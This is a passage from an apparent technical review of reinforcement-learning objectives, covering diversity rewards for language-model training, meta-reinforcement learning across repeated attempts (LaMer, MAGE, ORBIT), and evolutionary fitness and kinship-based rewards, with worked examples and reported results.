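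Suppose seven of eight answers are correct and use the same strategy, while the eighth is wrong and uses a different one. A set of four correct answers scores 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, while a set that includes the wrong answer scores 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Half of the 70 possible sets include the wrong answer, so the average score is 0.3125. The wrong answer gets an advantage of about +0.06, and each correct answer gets about −0.01.

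Orney and colleagues want this effect because a promising strategy may fail several times before it works. They contrast it with adding a diversity bonus to each answer's own reward. If the bonus is at most 0.5 and the model is right more than half the time, a wrong answer can never earn more than the average reward, however original it is. Under the product, the model still has an incentive to try something new as it improves.

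They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 53,000 mathematics problems. On new problems, Poly-EPO's pass@k was up to 20% higher than that of the methods they compared it with, and the gap widened with more attempts. GRPO did worse than the original model from about 32 attempts onwards, even with an added diversity bonus. During training, the number of different strategies among the correct answers fell under GRPO, stayed level with the added bonus, and rose steadily with Poly-EPO. The same model counted the strategies and judged diversity for the reward, which weakens the evidence from this rise. However, a check that didn't rely on this model also found more variety, with Poly-EPO's answers to the same question diverging much earlier in the text.

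Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, return to an added bonus but calculate it from the whole group. They convert each answer into a vector and measure how similar it is to the others. The group's diversity is the average of −ln(1 + m), where m is an answer's average similarity to the rest. An answer's bonus is the amount by which including it raises the group's diversity, multiplied by a weight λ that the designer chooses. If three answers are identical and a fourth has nothing in common with them, the fourth gets 0.31 before weighting and each of the others gets −0.11. The bonus doesn't depend on correctness, so an unusual answer earns it even when every answer in the group is wrong.

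Li and colleagues added the bonus to GRPO and two of its variants, GSPO and DAPO. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, average single-attempt accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 47.2% to 52.8% with GRPO, from 48.4% to 51.1% with GSPO, and from 51.7% to 53.8% with DAPO. In an arithmetic puzzle where the model must reach a target number, the number of problems for which it found at least two different correct solutions rose from 351 to 415. Unlike the pass@k training described earlier, the bonus increased variety without lowering single-attempt accuracy. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it also raised accuracy at every number of attempts tested.

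### When the best policy includes wrong answers

GX-Chen and colleagues criticise the product of reward and diversity because the policy that maximises it may not maximise reward. They give an example with two correct actions and one wrong one, and attribute the problem to the product rewarding varied sets of wrong actions more than repetitive sets of correct ones. This is overstated, because a set with only wrong actions scores 0. But a mixed set can score higher than a set of identical correct answers, as the example of the eight answers showed.

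The size of the effect depends on how many correct strategies exist. Suppose sets contain four episodes, diversity is measured as in Poly-EPO, and there is one correct strategy, while each wrong answer uses a strategy of its own. If the model is right with probability q, its expected score is q(4 − 3q)/4. A model that is always right scores 0.25, but the maximum is 0.33, at q = 2/3, so the best policy is wrong a third of the time. With two correct strategies, the best policy is wrong about 13% of the time. With three, it is always right, because correct answers alone provide enough variety.

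Hamid and colleagues' own analysis also supports this criticism. They prove that in one-step tasks, once a successful action becomes probable enough, their objective pushes the policy away from sets that contain only that action. They present this as protection against losing variety, but if only one action succeeds, it lowers the success rate. The grid-world results show no drop in success rate, but the slightly lower share of valid triangles fits the criticism.

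GX-Chen and colleagues' alternative, ROSA, encourages diverse answers without measuring diversity. The designer supplies several reward functions, each expressing a different idea of a good answer. The objective is the average, across these functions, of the highest score that any answer in the set achieves. If there are m equally likely functions and each accepts a different single answer, the best policy gives each of those answers with probability 1/m. Variety is the best response to uncertainty about what will earn the reward, as with the two slot machines in the discussion of max@k.

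In one test of ROSA, a 2-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics with four reward functions, each accepting correct answers in a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall accuracy. But the designer has to specify the kinds of answer in advance, which is easy for lengths and much harder for undiscovered proof strategies.

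Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRAL*, cite GX-Chen and colleagues without answering the criticism, but their new objective avoids the problem by dropping the term that rewarded diversity for its own sake. The model first writes several independent solutions, then reads a set of them and writes a final answer. The set's score is the average reward of the final answers written from it, so a wrong solution can still earn credit if it contains an idea that helps.

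A 4-billion-parameter model trained with SPIRAL was up to 13.5% more accurate than one trained with GRPO when the models repeatedly combined groups of four solutions into new ones. Both methods were allowed the same amount of generated text per problem in training. The two models did about equally well when each wrote one longer solution.

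## Joining several attempts into one long episode: meta-reinforcement learning

In SPIRAL, a first solution can earn credit for helping the model write a better final answer. Meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn, extends this to whole episodes, so an early attempt at a task can earn credit for improving later ones. The designer lets the agent attempt the task several times, preserves its memory when the environment resets, and trains it to maximise the combined return of all the attempts. Researchers call this series of attempts a trial. Training treats the trial as one long episode, so a goal that spans several attempts becomes an ordinary within-episode objective.

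### Four boxes and a map

In each trial, one of four closed boxes contains a prize, and the agent has three attempts. In each attempt it can either open one box or look at a map that shows where the prize is. The agent scores 1 each time it opens the box with the prize. The prize stays in the same box throughout the trial and moves to a random box at the start of the next one.

If each attempt is scored separately, looking at the map earns 0 and a first guess earns 0.25 on average, so an ordinary learner never looks at the map. Over the whole trial, looking at the map uses up the first attempt but guarantees the prize in the other two, for a total of 2. An agent that instead opens boxes and remembers which ones were empty finds the prize on its first, second or third attempt with a probability of one quarter each, and then keeps collecting it. Its expected total is (3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.5.

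The agent needs both memory and credit for later attempts, as the best totals under each arrangement show:

| | Each attempt scored separately | Whole trial scored |
|---|---|---|
| No memory across resets | 0.75, by guessing | 0.75, by guessing |
| Memory across resets | 1.5, by searching | 2, by looking at the map first |

Memory alone lets the agent avoid boxes it knows are empty, but gives it no reason to give up an attempt for the map. If the agent were scored on the whole trial but had no memory, it would forget what the map showed.

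A discount factor g per attempt makes the map less attractive. The map is then worth g + g², and searching is worth 0.25 + 0.5g + 0.75g². The map is better only if g is above about 0.41.

Carrying memory across resets is a form of state augmentation. The tasks must vary between trials for the agent to learn how to use that memory. If the prize were always in the third box, the agent would learn to open that box without learning how to search.

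### The origin of the method

The method dates back to *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), whose title refers to using one reinforcement learning algorithm to learn another. The policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers called its hidden state from one step to the next. The program keeps the hidden state when an episode ends and clears it only at the end of a trial. At every step, the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward for that action, and a signal for whether the episode has ended.

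Learning therefore happens at two speeds. The training algorithm changes the network's weights slowly, over many trials. Within a trial, the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts only through its hidden state. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, points out that this gives the agent a reason to explore early even without a novelty bonus, because what it discovers can raise its reward in the remaining episodes.

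In one test, Duan and colleagues had the agent search for a target in mazes that it saw from the inside. The maze and its target stayed the same throughout a trial. They trained the agent on trials of two episodes, then tested it on new mazes for up to five episodes each. When it reached the target in small mazes, it took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it was using what it had seen. But it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

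### LaMer: trials for language agents

A language model can carry its memory from one attempt to the next as text. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LaMer, a system that gives a model up to three attempts at a task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. That attempt's prompt contains the earlier attempts and the reflections. A success earns 10 points and ends the trial, while a failure earns nothing.

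LaMer gives each action credit for rewards in the current episode and in later ones:

credit = rest of this episode's return + γ · (next episode's return) + γ² · (return of the episode after that)

Here γ is the cross-episode discount factor, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.6. A separate discount factor applies to the steps within each episode. Without that second factor, if the model first succeeds on its third attempt, the actions in that attempt get a credit of 10, those in the second get 6, and those in the first get 3.6. The model is also trained on its reflections, using the rewards of the attempts that follow them.

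Because a trial stops at the first success, LaMer's objective is closely related to pass@k. With γ = 1, the expected return would be 10 times the probability of at least one success in three attempts. Setting γ to 0.6 makes earlier successes worth more. Unlike in pass@k, the agent can learn from its earlier attempts. In the box game, it finds the prize in 58% of trials if it guesses independently three times, 75% if it remembers its earlier guesses, and 100% if it looks at the map.

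Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes two boxes onto targets and can't pull them back.
- MineSweeper, on a board of 36 cells with three hidden mines.
- Webshop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description.
- ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

They compared LaMer with four ordinary training algorithms and three methods that prompt the model without training it, including Reflexion, which also uses written reflections. The strongest of the training algorithms was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same state. LaMer used GiGPO as well, so comparing LaMer with ordinary GiGPO training shows the effect of joining the attempts. For each task, ordinary training used 24 separate episodes per update, while LaMer used eight trials of up to three episodes.

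The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one or three attempts. In the "GiGPO with memory" column, the model was trained on separate episodes but could see its earlier attempts and reflections during the test.

| Task | GiGPO, 1 attempt | GiGPO, 3 attempts | GiGPO with memory, 3 attempts | LaMer, 1 attempt | LaMer, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
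| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On these three tasks, no prompting method had a success rate above 13% within three attempts. GiGPO gained little from repeated attempts because it had settled into a narrow range of behaviour. LaMer started lower on MineSweeper and Webshop but gained much more from the second and third attempts, as one would expect from an agent that gives up some immediate success for information. Sokoban is different because the whole board is visible from the start, so an earlier attempt can only help the model work out a better plan.

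LaMer also did better than ordinary training on tasks unlike those in training. After training on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld, it solved 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. With a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LaMer solved 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, compared with 6.3% for GiGPO, and 65.6% of MineSweeper games, compared with 42.2%.

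A discount factor γ of 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and Webshop, while MineSweeper benefited from a value of about 0.9. On all three tasks, the model did best with only the reflections in the prompt, though by less than a point on Sokoban. On MineSweeper, it solved 80.5% of boards this way, compared with 74.4% when the prompt also contained the earlier attempts and 69.5% when it contained only the attempts.

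### Does the agent need more than a memory?

GiGPO training never showed the model a record of earlier attempts, so its weaker results with memory could partly reflect unfamiliarity with such records. Evidence from other games also suggests that memory alone isn't enough. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on two others. They trained one version on single episodes and another, called ORBIT, on trials of three episodes, with a point for each success.

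In Mastermind, where the player must work out a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses, the original model succeeded in 27% of third episodes. Training on single episodes lowered this to 21%, while ORBIT reached 59%. In a maze where the agent could see only the squares next to it, the figures were 22%, 45% and 55%. After failing the first maze episode, ORBIT visited an average of 4.69 new squares in the second, compared with 4.11 after single-episode training and 1.64 for the original model. The small difference in new squares between the two trained versions suggests that single-episode training had already taught the model much of what it needed to explore a maze.

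Larger models gained most in the third episode and least in the first, where the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may use the first episode more to gather information. The success rates are consistent with this but don't show why the early attempts failed.

### MAGE: rewarding improvement over the last episode

*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to do well at the end of a trial, even if its first attempts are poor. Each episode's reward is its score minus the previous episode's score, which counts as 0 for the first episode. This is the signed difference from the 0-or-10 example, applied to a trial with a fixed end.

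Let R₁, R₂ and so on up to R_N be the scores of the N episodes. If later rewards count in full, the total reward is

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) + … + (R_N − R_{N−1}) = R_N

Every score except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total equals the last score. In the box game, looking at the map is then worth 1, because it guarantees the prize on the third attempt, while searching with memory is worth 0.75.

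With a cross-episode discount factor g below 1, the earlier scores don't cancel completely. As in the 0-or-10 example, each one keeps a share 1 − g of its discounted weight, so the score of episode n counts with weight g^(n−1) − g^n, or (1 − g) · g^(n−1). The last score is never subtracted. The total is therefore

(1 − g) · (R₁ + gR₂ + … + g^(N−2)R_{N−1}) + g^(N−1)R_N

Yang and colleagues set g to 0.6 and used three episodes, which gives 0.4R₁ + 0.24R₂ + 0.36R₃. The first episode has slightly more weight than the last, although they describe the final episode's reward as the main objective. The difference is still much smaller than in LaMer. Without the early stop, LaMer's weights would be 1, 0.6 and 0.36, so the first score would count almost three times as much as the last.

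To calculate an action's credit, LaMer adds each later episode's own return. The formula printed in the MAGE paper instead adds each later episode's full credit, which already includes rewards from the episodes after it, so some rewards count twice. If the training program follows this formula exactly, actions in the first episode have weights of 0.4, −0.12 and 0.72 on the three scores. That would favour the final episode much more strongly, but also slightly penalise first-episode actions that help only in the second episode.

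A second discount factor of 0.95 applies to each step within an episode, so a reward at the end of a 12-step episode is worth about 0.57 of its full value when viewed from the first step. The current episode therefore gets credit for about 0.6 × 0.57, or 0.34, of the value of an improvement in the next episode. If all episodes have the same length, this second discount multiplies every improvement reward by the same amount, so it doesn't change the relative weights above.

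The improvement reward and LaMer's stopping rule also give the same return when an agent never fails again after its first success. Every later improvement is 0, so the agent earns one reward, at its first success, just as it would if the trial had stopped there. With g = 0.6, the map has a value of 0.6 and searching has a value of 0.49 under both rules. The rules differ when an agent can succeed and then fail, because MAGE's reward penalizes the later failure.

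### MAGE's results

Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with GiGPO on trials of three episodes, using written reflections as the model's memory. They used three of LaMer's tasks and added two games against opponents, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game. The agent faced the same opponent throughout a trial but wasn't told how the opponent played. Some tic-tac-toe opponents searched ahead, some had favourite patterns, and some moved at random. The poker opponents ranged from cautious to aggressive.

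Some opponents are easier to beat, so a high score may reflect a weak opponent rather than a good strategy. The training program therefore compared the agent's results only with other results against the same opponent. In tic-tac-toe, this gave a success rate of 67.2%, versus 54.7% when the program compared results across opponents.

The main results give the percentage of trials with at least one success by the final tested episode:

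| Task | GiGPO | LaMer, rerun by Yang and colleagues | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| ALFWorld | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| Webshop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |

In Kuhn poker, both GiGPO and MAGE reached the theoretical limit given by Yang and colleagues, so that result doesn't show which is better. All the scores are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test trials per task. If so, MAGE's lead over LaMer was nine trials in tic-tac-toe and only two in ALFWorld. The Webshop result is much clearer, though MAGE had trained on three episodes and reached 100% only by the fifth. The ALFWorld result covers ten episodes. A measure that counts any success so far can rise with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing from them.

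LaMer originally beat GiGPO by 14 percentage points on Webshop and 12 on Sokoban, but in the rerun it was behind on both. One difference between the set-ups is that Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before acting, while Jiang and colleagues turned that mode off during training. The advantage of trials over separate episodes may therefore depend on such differences.

Yang and colleagues also compared reward rules while keeping the trials and memory the same. With plain scores and credit for later episodes, the agent reached 89.8% on ALFWorld but improved by only about 0.8 percentage points across episodes on Webshop. Plain scores without that credit gave lower final results than the improvement reward. The version without credit is the closest experimental match to the searcher in the box game, which remembers earlier attempts but earns nothing for helping later ones.

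### Longer trials are harder to learn from

Joining episodes increases the number of actions between a useful discovery and its reward. Duan and colleagues saw this hurt RL² in small random MDPs. RL² earned 156.2 points with ten episodes per trial, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed method, but with 100 episodes it earned 1,914, compared with 1,974 for the best hand-designed method.

A similar gap appeared when the agent had 500 plays on 50 slot machines. It earned 438.9 points, compared with 463.7 for a method based on the Gittins index, a classic solution to this kind of problem. The same network matched that method when trained to imitate it. The network could therefore represent a better strategy, but reinforcement learning hadn't found it.

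The designer can make the problem easier by tracing each reward more precisely to the episode that caused it. ORBIT gives every action in a trial the same credit, based on the total number of successes. If the agent succeeds twice and then fails, the actions in the failed episode get as much credit as those in the successful ones. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits each episode only for its own reward and those of later episodes. In the same trial, the three episodes would get 2, 1 and 0 before the baseline is subtracted. The baseline for each episode is the average reward at the same position in other trials, so first attempts are compared with first attempts.

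Xiao and colleagues' agent answers questions with a search engine and reflects on its answer without being told whether it was right. It did better than strong alternatives by 9.2% to 19.3% in relative terms. They also tested a version that ignores rewards in episodes set aside for exploration, and found that it helped on a task that needed many searches. In the box game, this would remove the agent's incentive to guess on the first attempt, but the designer must decide in advance which attempts are for exploring.

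### More computation for each update

Separate episodes can run in parallel, but each attempt in a trial has to wait for the one before it. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, LaMer took about twice as long to train as ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of episodes. *RubricEM* (2026), which trains agents to write long research reports, reduces the waiting by updating the part that writes reflections while other attempts are still running.

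Memory is also a constraint for language models, because the record of earlier attempts grows with each one. Lin and colleagues limited their trials to three episodes so that the full record would fit within the model's limit of 32,768 tokens, the units of text it processes. Xiao and colleagues found that keeping only the previous attempt also worked well. For agents in simulated environments, *METTA* (2026) uses a neural memory whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the history, and reports that training takes much less computation than with transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

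*Meta-TTL* (2026) learns a general prompt instead of training the model's weights. The prompt describes how a language model should use its earlier attempts, for example by keeping the best approach so far and exploring through small changes. This doesn't require GPU training, but the model still has to make its attempts one after another.

### The boundary at the end of the trial

Each trial ends with its own reset, and the return doesn't include rewards that come after it. In the box game, the map is worth 2 at the start of a three-attempt trial but nothing on the last attempt, even if the prize will stay in the same place for a fourth attempt.

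A short trial can therefore make useful exploration look worthless. Suppose there are 100 boxes and the map takes three attempts to read. In a three-attempt trial, reading it earns 0 and searching earns 0.06 on average, so the agent should search. In a ten-attempt trial, reading the map earns 7 and searching earns 0.55.

Designers can't always choose a trial long enough to include every benefit. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes tasks that an agent can learn within tens of episodes from those that may take tens of thousands. Training on complete trials is difficult for the longer tasks, so researchers often update the learner partway through a trial. These updates leave out later rewards, which biases the result.

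Agents also differ in how they perform beyond the number of attempts they were trained on. The RL² agent trained on two-episode trials took 42.6 steps in its third episode and 43.9 in its fifth, slightly more than in its second. MAGE, trained on three episodes, kept solving more Webshop tasks up to the fifth. Neither agent was trained to prepare for the extra episodes, although an outer training loop can let later episodes influence earlier behaviour without the designer intending it.

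## Evolutionary fitness as a reward

Biological fitness is an organism's success at leaving copies of its genes, and those copies can keep multiplying long after the organism dies. If each life is treated as an episode, an organism's fitness depends largely on later episodes. There is no set limit on how many of them count, unlike in meta-reinforcement learning, where the designer decides how many attempts count towards a trial's return.

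Suppose organism A raises four young, each of which raises one, while organism B raises three, each of which raises two. When the parents die, A has four descendants to B's three, but a generation later B leads by six to four. A score calculated at the end of the parents' lives would rank them in the wrong order.

Fitness also depends on rivals. If food limits the population and a random share of each generation starves, a family with two young per parent becomes a larger share of the population when other families have one, and a smaller share when they have three, even if its own behaviour is the same in both cases. Small differences compound. If two families start at equal size and one grows 5% faster per generation, it is about 11 times as large as the other after 50 generations.

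### Selecting whole policies

Evolutionary algorithms can use scores that depend on rivals or on events long after a run ends, because they need only one number per policy and never break it down into rewards for single steps. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate policies and gives each one a score, called its fitness. It then copies the better policies, makes random changes to the copies, and repeats the process.

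*Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, 1999) illustrates this with a grid of 25 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner, moves right or down until it leaves the grid, and collects the number in each square it visits. A policy is a list of 25 moves, one per square. Five example policies score 8, 9, 17, 11 and 16, and the best possible score is 17.

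Their algorithm copies policies in proportion to their scores. The five scores add up to 61, so among five new policies, the best policy, which scored 17, would average 5 × 17/61, or 1.4 copies, and the worst would average 0.7. Selection weakens if every score rises by the same amount. If every policy scored 100 points more, the best and worst would average 1.04 and 0.96 copies, and selection would almost stop.

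Many algorithms use only the order of the scores, for example by keeping the best two of the five policies regardless of the gaps between them. Selection by rank suits biological fitness, where it may be clear which of two families is doing better but not how to score either one fairly. However, the order can change with the competition, so a policy that beats this generation's rivals may lose to the next generation's.

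Because the program scores whole policies, it doesn't learn which step mattered. In the grid, moving down from one square near the start loses the agent 5 points. A learner that estimates the value of each action would eventually value that move at 8 and the alternative at 15, so it could correct the mistake directly. The evolutionary algorithm removes the mistake only because policies that contain it tend to leave fewer copies. The policy that scores 17 visits only nine squares. Its moves for the other 16 don't affect its score, so the program copies good and bad ones alike.

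### Choosing a reward that makes a learner fit

Animals also learn during their lives, but they can't learn from their fitness, because no animal finds out how many great-grandchildren it will have. They learn from signals such as hunger, pain and curiosity, which evolution has shaped. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used this division to define an optimal reward:

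r* = the reward function r that maximises the expected value of F(h)

Here h is the history of one lifetime, in which an agent learns from the reward function r in a randomly drawn environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime. The agent tries to maximise the reward, while the outer search scores r by the agent's fitness, averaged over many environments.

This definition allows the best reward to differ from fitness itself. In the first experiment, an agent moved around a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. It could eat only by opening a closed box and immediately eating the food before it escaped. Its fitness was the number of times it ate. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps and contained food for the next 10,000.

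Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version gave 0.5 for eating with both boxes open and 0.3 for eating with one open. It gave −0.01 when the agent was hungry and a box was half open, and −0.05 at all other hungry moments. Opening an empty box was therefore slightly better than doing nothing. The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, so it had already learned where to go and what to do when food appeared. With the best reward that depended only on eating, the agent mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

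In the second experiment, a worm appeared at the end of one of three corridors, and each time the agent ate it, a new worm appeared in one of the other two. The agent couldn't see the worm from a distance, and it planned as if its current observation contained all the relevant information, so it expected food where it had found food before. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for an agent that moved at random.

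The best reward led to 408.7 worms. It combined a small reward for eating with a large one for actions the agent had not taken recently. The second reward was equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. Unlike a count bonus, it recovers with time, so the agent kept checking all three corridors throughout its life.

In both experiments the best reward made up for a weakness in the learner, which had too little time in the first and a wrong model of the world in the second. Singh and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants. Potential-based shaping would not have helped the worm-eater, because shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the policy that was optimal under the worm-eater's faulty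 model was the one that got stuck.

The experiments tested only part of the problem of fitness, because fitness was measured as food eaten in one lifetime, with no rivals or descendants. The search also took a lot of computation, since evaluating each reward function required many complete lifetimes.

### Rewards that compete with each other

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) evolve rewards that compete with one another. Each member of the population pairs a reward, written as a short program, with a policy trained on it. The system tests every policy on every reward. A pair survives only if its policy scores higher on its own reward than all the other policies and random behaviour. If the policy trained on reward A scores 10 on A, but the policy trained on reward B scores 12 on A, the system drops A and its policy. The comparison uses only the order of scores under the same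 reward, so a program can't survive by producing larger numbers.

One language model then examines the results, chooses parents and describes the changes to make. A second model writes the new reward programs. In one run of a card game, a policy trained on an arithmetic puzzle eliminated several specialist policies by outscoring them on the rewards they were trained on. The next rounds produced new puzzles that restored some of the lost variety.

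A reward program may keep a record of earlier steps, but the record resets at the end of each episode. Each policy therefore trains on an ordinary single-episode objective, and only the selection rule compares policies with each other.

Bolouri and colleagues trained a controller for 10,000 episodes to choose among 15 evolved policies on ten new card tasks, then compared it with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. The controller won 62% of the comparisons, or 53% when the system evolved its rewards without the planning model. Both figures are averages over three evolutionary runs, and the 10,000-episode count excludes the evolution of the 15 policies.

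### A reward for copies of one's genes

Searching for a reward takes an inner loop, in which agents learn during their lives, and an outer loop of selection across lives. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) removes the outer loop. A simulation can count every living copy of every gene, so the paper uses that count as the reward.

Each agent has a list of genes. The kinship k between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their genes match. At each step, a living agent i earns the sum of k(i, j) over every agent j alive at the next step, including itself. For example, if the only agents alive at the next step are i and a sibling that shares half its genes, i earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

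When the agent dies, it receives a final reward for the relatives that outlive it:

final reward = Σ γ^(t−T) · Σ k(i, j)

The outer sum runs over all times t from the agent's death at T onwards, and the inner sum runs over the agents alive at each time. Two half-related children contribute 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 per step before discounting. If they live indefinitely and γ is 0.9, the final reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

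Together, the two rules reward each agent with the discounted number of copies of its genes over all future time. The counting continues unchanged after an agent dies, so its death only removes one copy from the total. RND similarly lets the return from novelty continue after a game ends.

An agent may therefore gain by giving up its life. Suppose an old agent can live for five more steps, or die now and leave its food to a relative that would live for ten steps with the food and starve immediately without it. With γ = 0.9, the agent's own five steps are worth 4.1, and the relative's ten steps are worth 6.5 multiplied by its kinship to the agent. The agent should leave the food to an identical copy, whose ten steps are worth 6.5 to it, but not to a child with kinship 0.5, whose ten steps are worth only 3.3.

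The reward doesn't fully capture fitness. It counts copies instead of the family's share of the population, so rivals affect it only when they take food or attack. Discounting also limits how far into the future the compounding counts. At γ = 0.9, a descendant alive 50 steps from now adds only 0.5% of its kinship to the total.

### Estimating the reward after death

To compute a final reward directly, the program would have to continue the simulation after each death. Abrantes and colleagues calculate that in a world with room for 100 agents, 88 more steps would bring the error below 0.1 at γ = 0.9. They avoid this wait by using the surviving relatives' value estimates, which predict how many copies of those relatives' genes will be alive later. The dying agent receives the average of these estimates, weighted by kinship, or zero if it has no surviving relatives.

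The shortcut gives the right answer for identical relatives but not for partial ones, because an identical copy has the same interest in the future as the dead agent had. The table assumes that the survivors live indefinitely, their value estimates are accurate, and γ is 0.9.

| Survivors | Exact final reward | Estimate from relatives' values |
|---|---|---|
| One identical copy | 10 | 10 |
| Two identical copies | 20 | 20 |
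| One half-related child | 5 | 10 |
| Two half-related children, half-related to each other | 10 | 15 |

The error arises because a child's value counts all of the child's genes, although the parent shares only half of them, and dividing by the total kinship cancels the weight that should have corrected for this. An agent survived by a single distant cousin would get the same estimate as one survived by an identical copy. Evolutionary Value-Decomposition Networks (E-VDN), the learning algorithm built on this shortcut, therefore departs from the stated reward when relatives share only some of their genes.

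### Two simulated worlds

Abrantes and colleagues tested E-VDN in two versions of a 50 × 50 grid that started with five unrelated agents. An agent had to eat one unit of food per step and could live for up to 50 steps. It could also attack a neighbour, and it captured half of the neighbour's food if the attack was fatal. Each run lasted about 500 steps, long enough for many lifetimes.

In the asexual version, an agent with enough food produced an identical copy of itself, so kinship was always 0 or 1. In the sexual version, two neighbouring agents had a child that took a random half of its 32 genes from each parent. Neither version had mutations, and genes served only as labels for measuring kinship. Neural networks controlled the agents' behaviour. The asexual version used five networks, while all agents in the sexual version shared one.

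The agents could see the kinship of nearby agents, the size of their own family and the size of the whole population. These inputs are a partial form of state augmentation, since the reward depends on the family's size. But the problem still changed as other agents learned, so the program discarded old experience instead of reusing it for training.

In the asexual version, behaviour developed in four stages:

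1. The agents learned to survive and to attack every agent they met.
2. They gathered enough food to reproduce. As families grew, relatives met more often and killed each other more often.
3. They learned to recognise relatives and spare them, and average lifespan reached its highest level.
4. Old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives eat them. Lifespans fell, but the population grew.

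Abrantes and colleagues tested whether the last behaviour helped by blocking all attacks within one family. Over 90 test runs, that family ended up smaller than when it could pass on food this way. Before the fourth stage, blocking attacks made the family larger instead, so the benefit depended on which relatives the agents ate.

The main account of these stages comes from training with a denser reward based on how much food relatives collected. The same stages appeared less smoothly with the kinship reward itself, because some families learned faster than others and the slower ones later disrupted them.

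In the sexual version, training improved the survival of the founders' genes. Agents that were ready to reproduce gathered in one region of the map, which helped them find mates. Abrantes and colleagues report no comparison with another method for this version.

### The comparison with CMA-ES

For the asexual version, Abrantes and colleagues compared E-VDN with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidate network weights from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best-ranked candidates. They first scored each candidate by its family's size summed over time, then switched to the family's size after 500 steps once the agents could survive and reproduce. Both methods used 20 processors.

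E-VDN produced larger populations, longer lives and more births than CMA-ES. When the two best families from each method shared a world, the E-VDN families quickly drove the CMA-ES families to extinction. The CMA-ES families had learned to sweep across the map in a diagonal line, which let each patch of food regrow before they returned. This worked when one family had the world to itself but failed against competitors.

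The result supports the argument that knowing which steps mattered helps, but the comparison was uneven. CMA-ES slows down sharply as networks grow, so both methods had to use a network of about 24,000 weights instead of the larger one with 244,000. CMA-ES was also not designed for problems in which the other agents keep learning, as Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge. The objectives differed too, since E-VDN maximised a discounted count of relatives while CMA-ES ended up maximising family size at a single moment. The experiment doesn't show how E-VDN would perform against evolutionary methods built for competition.

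### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, doubt that these worlds clearly produced social behaviour beyond that of ordinary teams. Kinship can create relationships that teams can't. For example, if agent A shares 60% of its genes with both B and C, but B and C share only 20% with each other, A may have reason to help both even while they fight each other.

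Rosseau and colleagues' own experiments use a simpler game. Each agent can help its partner by giving up c of its own payoff to add b to its partner's. Both do better if both help than if neither does, but a selfish agent never helps. Rosseau and colleagues add the partner's payoff, multiplied by the two agents' genetic similarity h, to the agent's reward. Helping then changes the agent's reward by hb − c, so the agent benefits from helping when hb is greater than c. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule. If c is 1 and b is 4, an agent should help partners that share more than a quarter of its genes.

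The experiment used 64 agents, one for each combination of six genes with two variants. The agents could tell their partners apart but couldn't see their genes. They learned to help the partners that Hamilton's rule predicted they would help, and without the kinship term none of them helped. Since the rule follows directly from the reward, this result mainly confirms that the agents maximised their reward. Each agent maximised only its immediate reward, and no agent was born or died, so the experiment tests kinship but not fitness over generations.

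For worlds with births and deaths, Rosseau and colleagues propose three rewards, which they have not yet tested:

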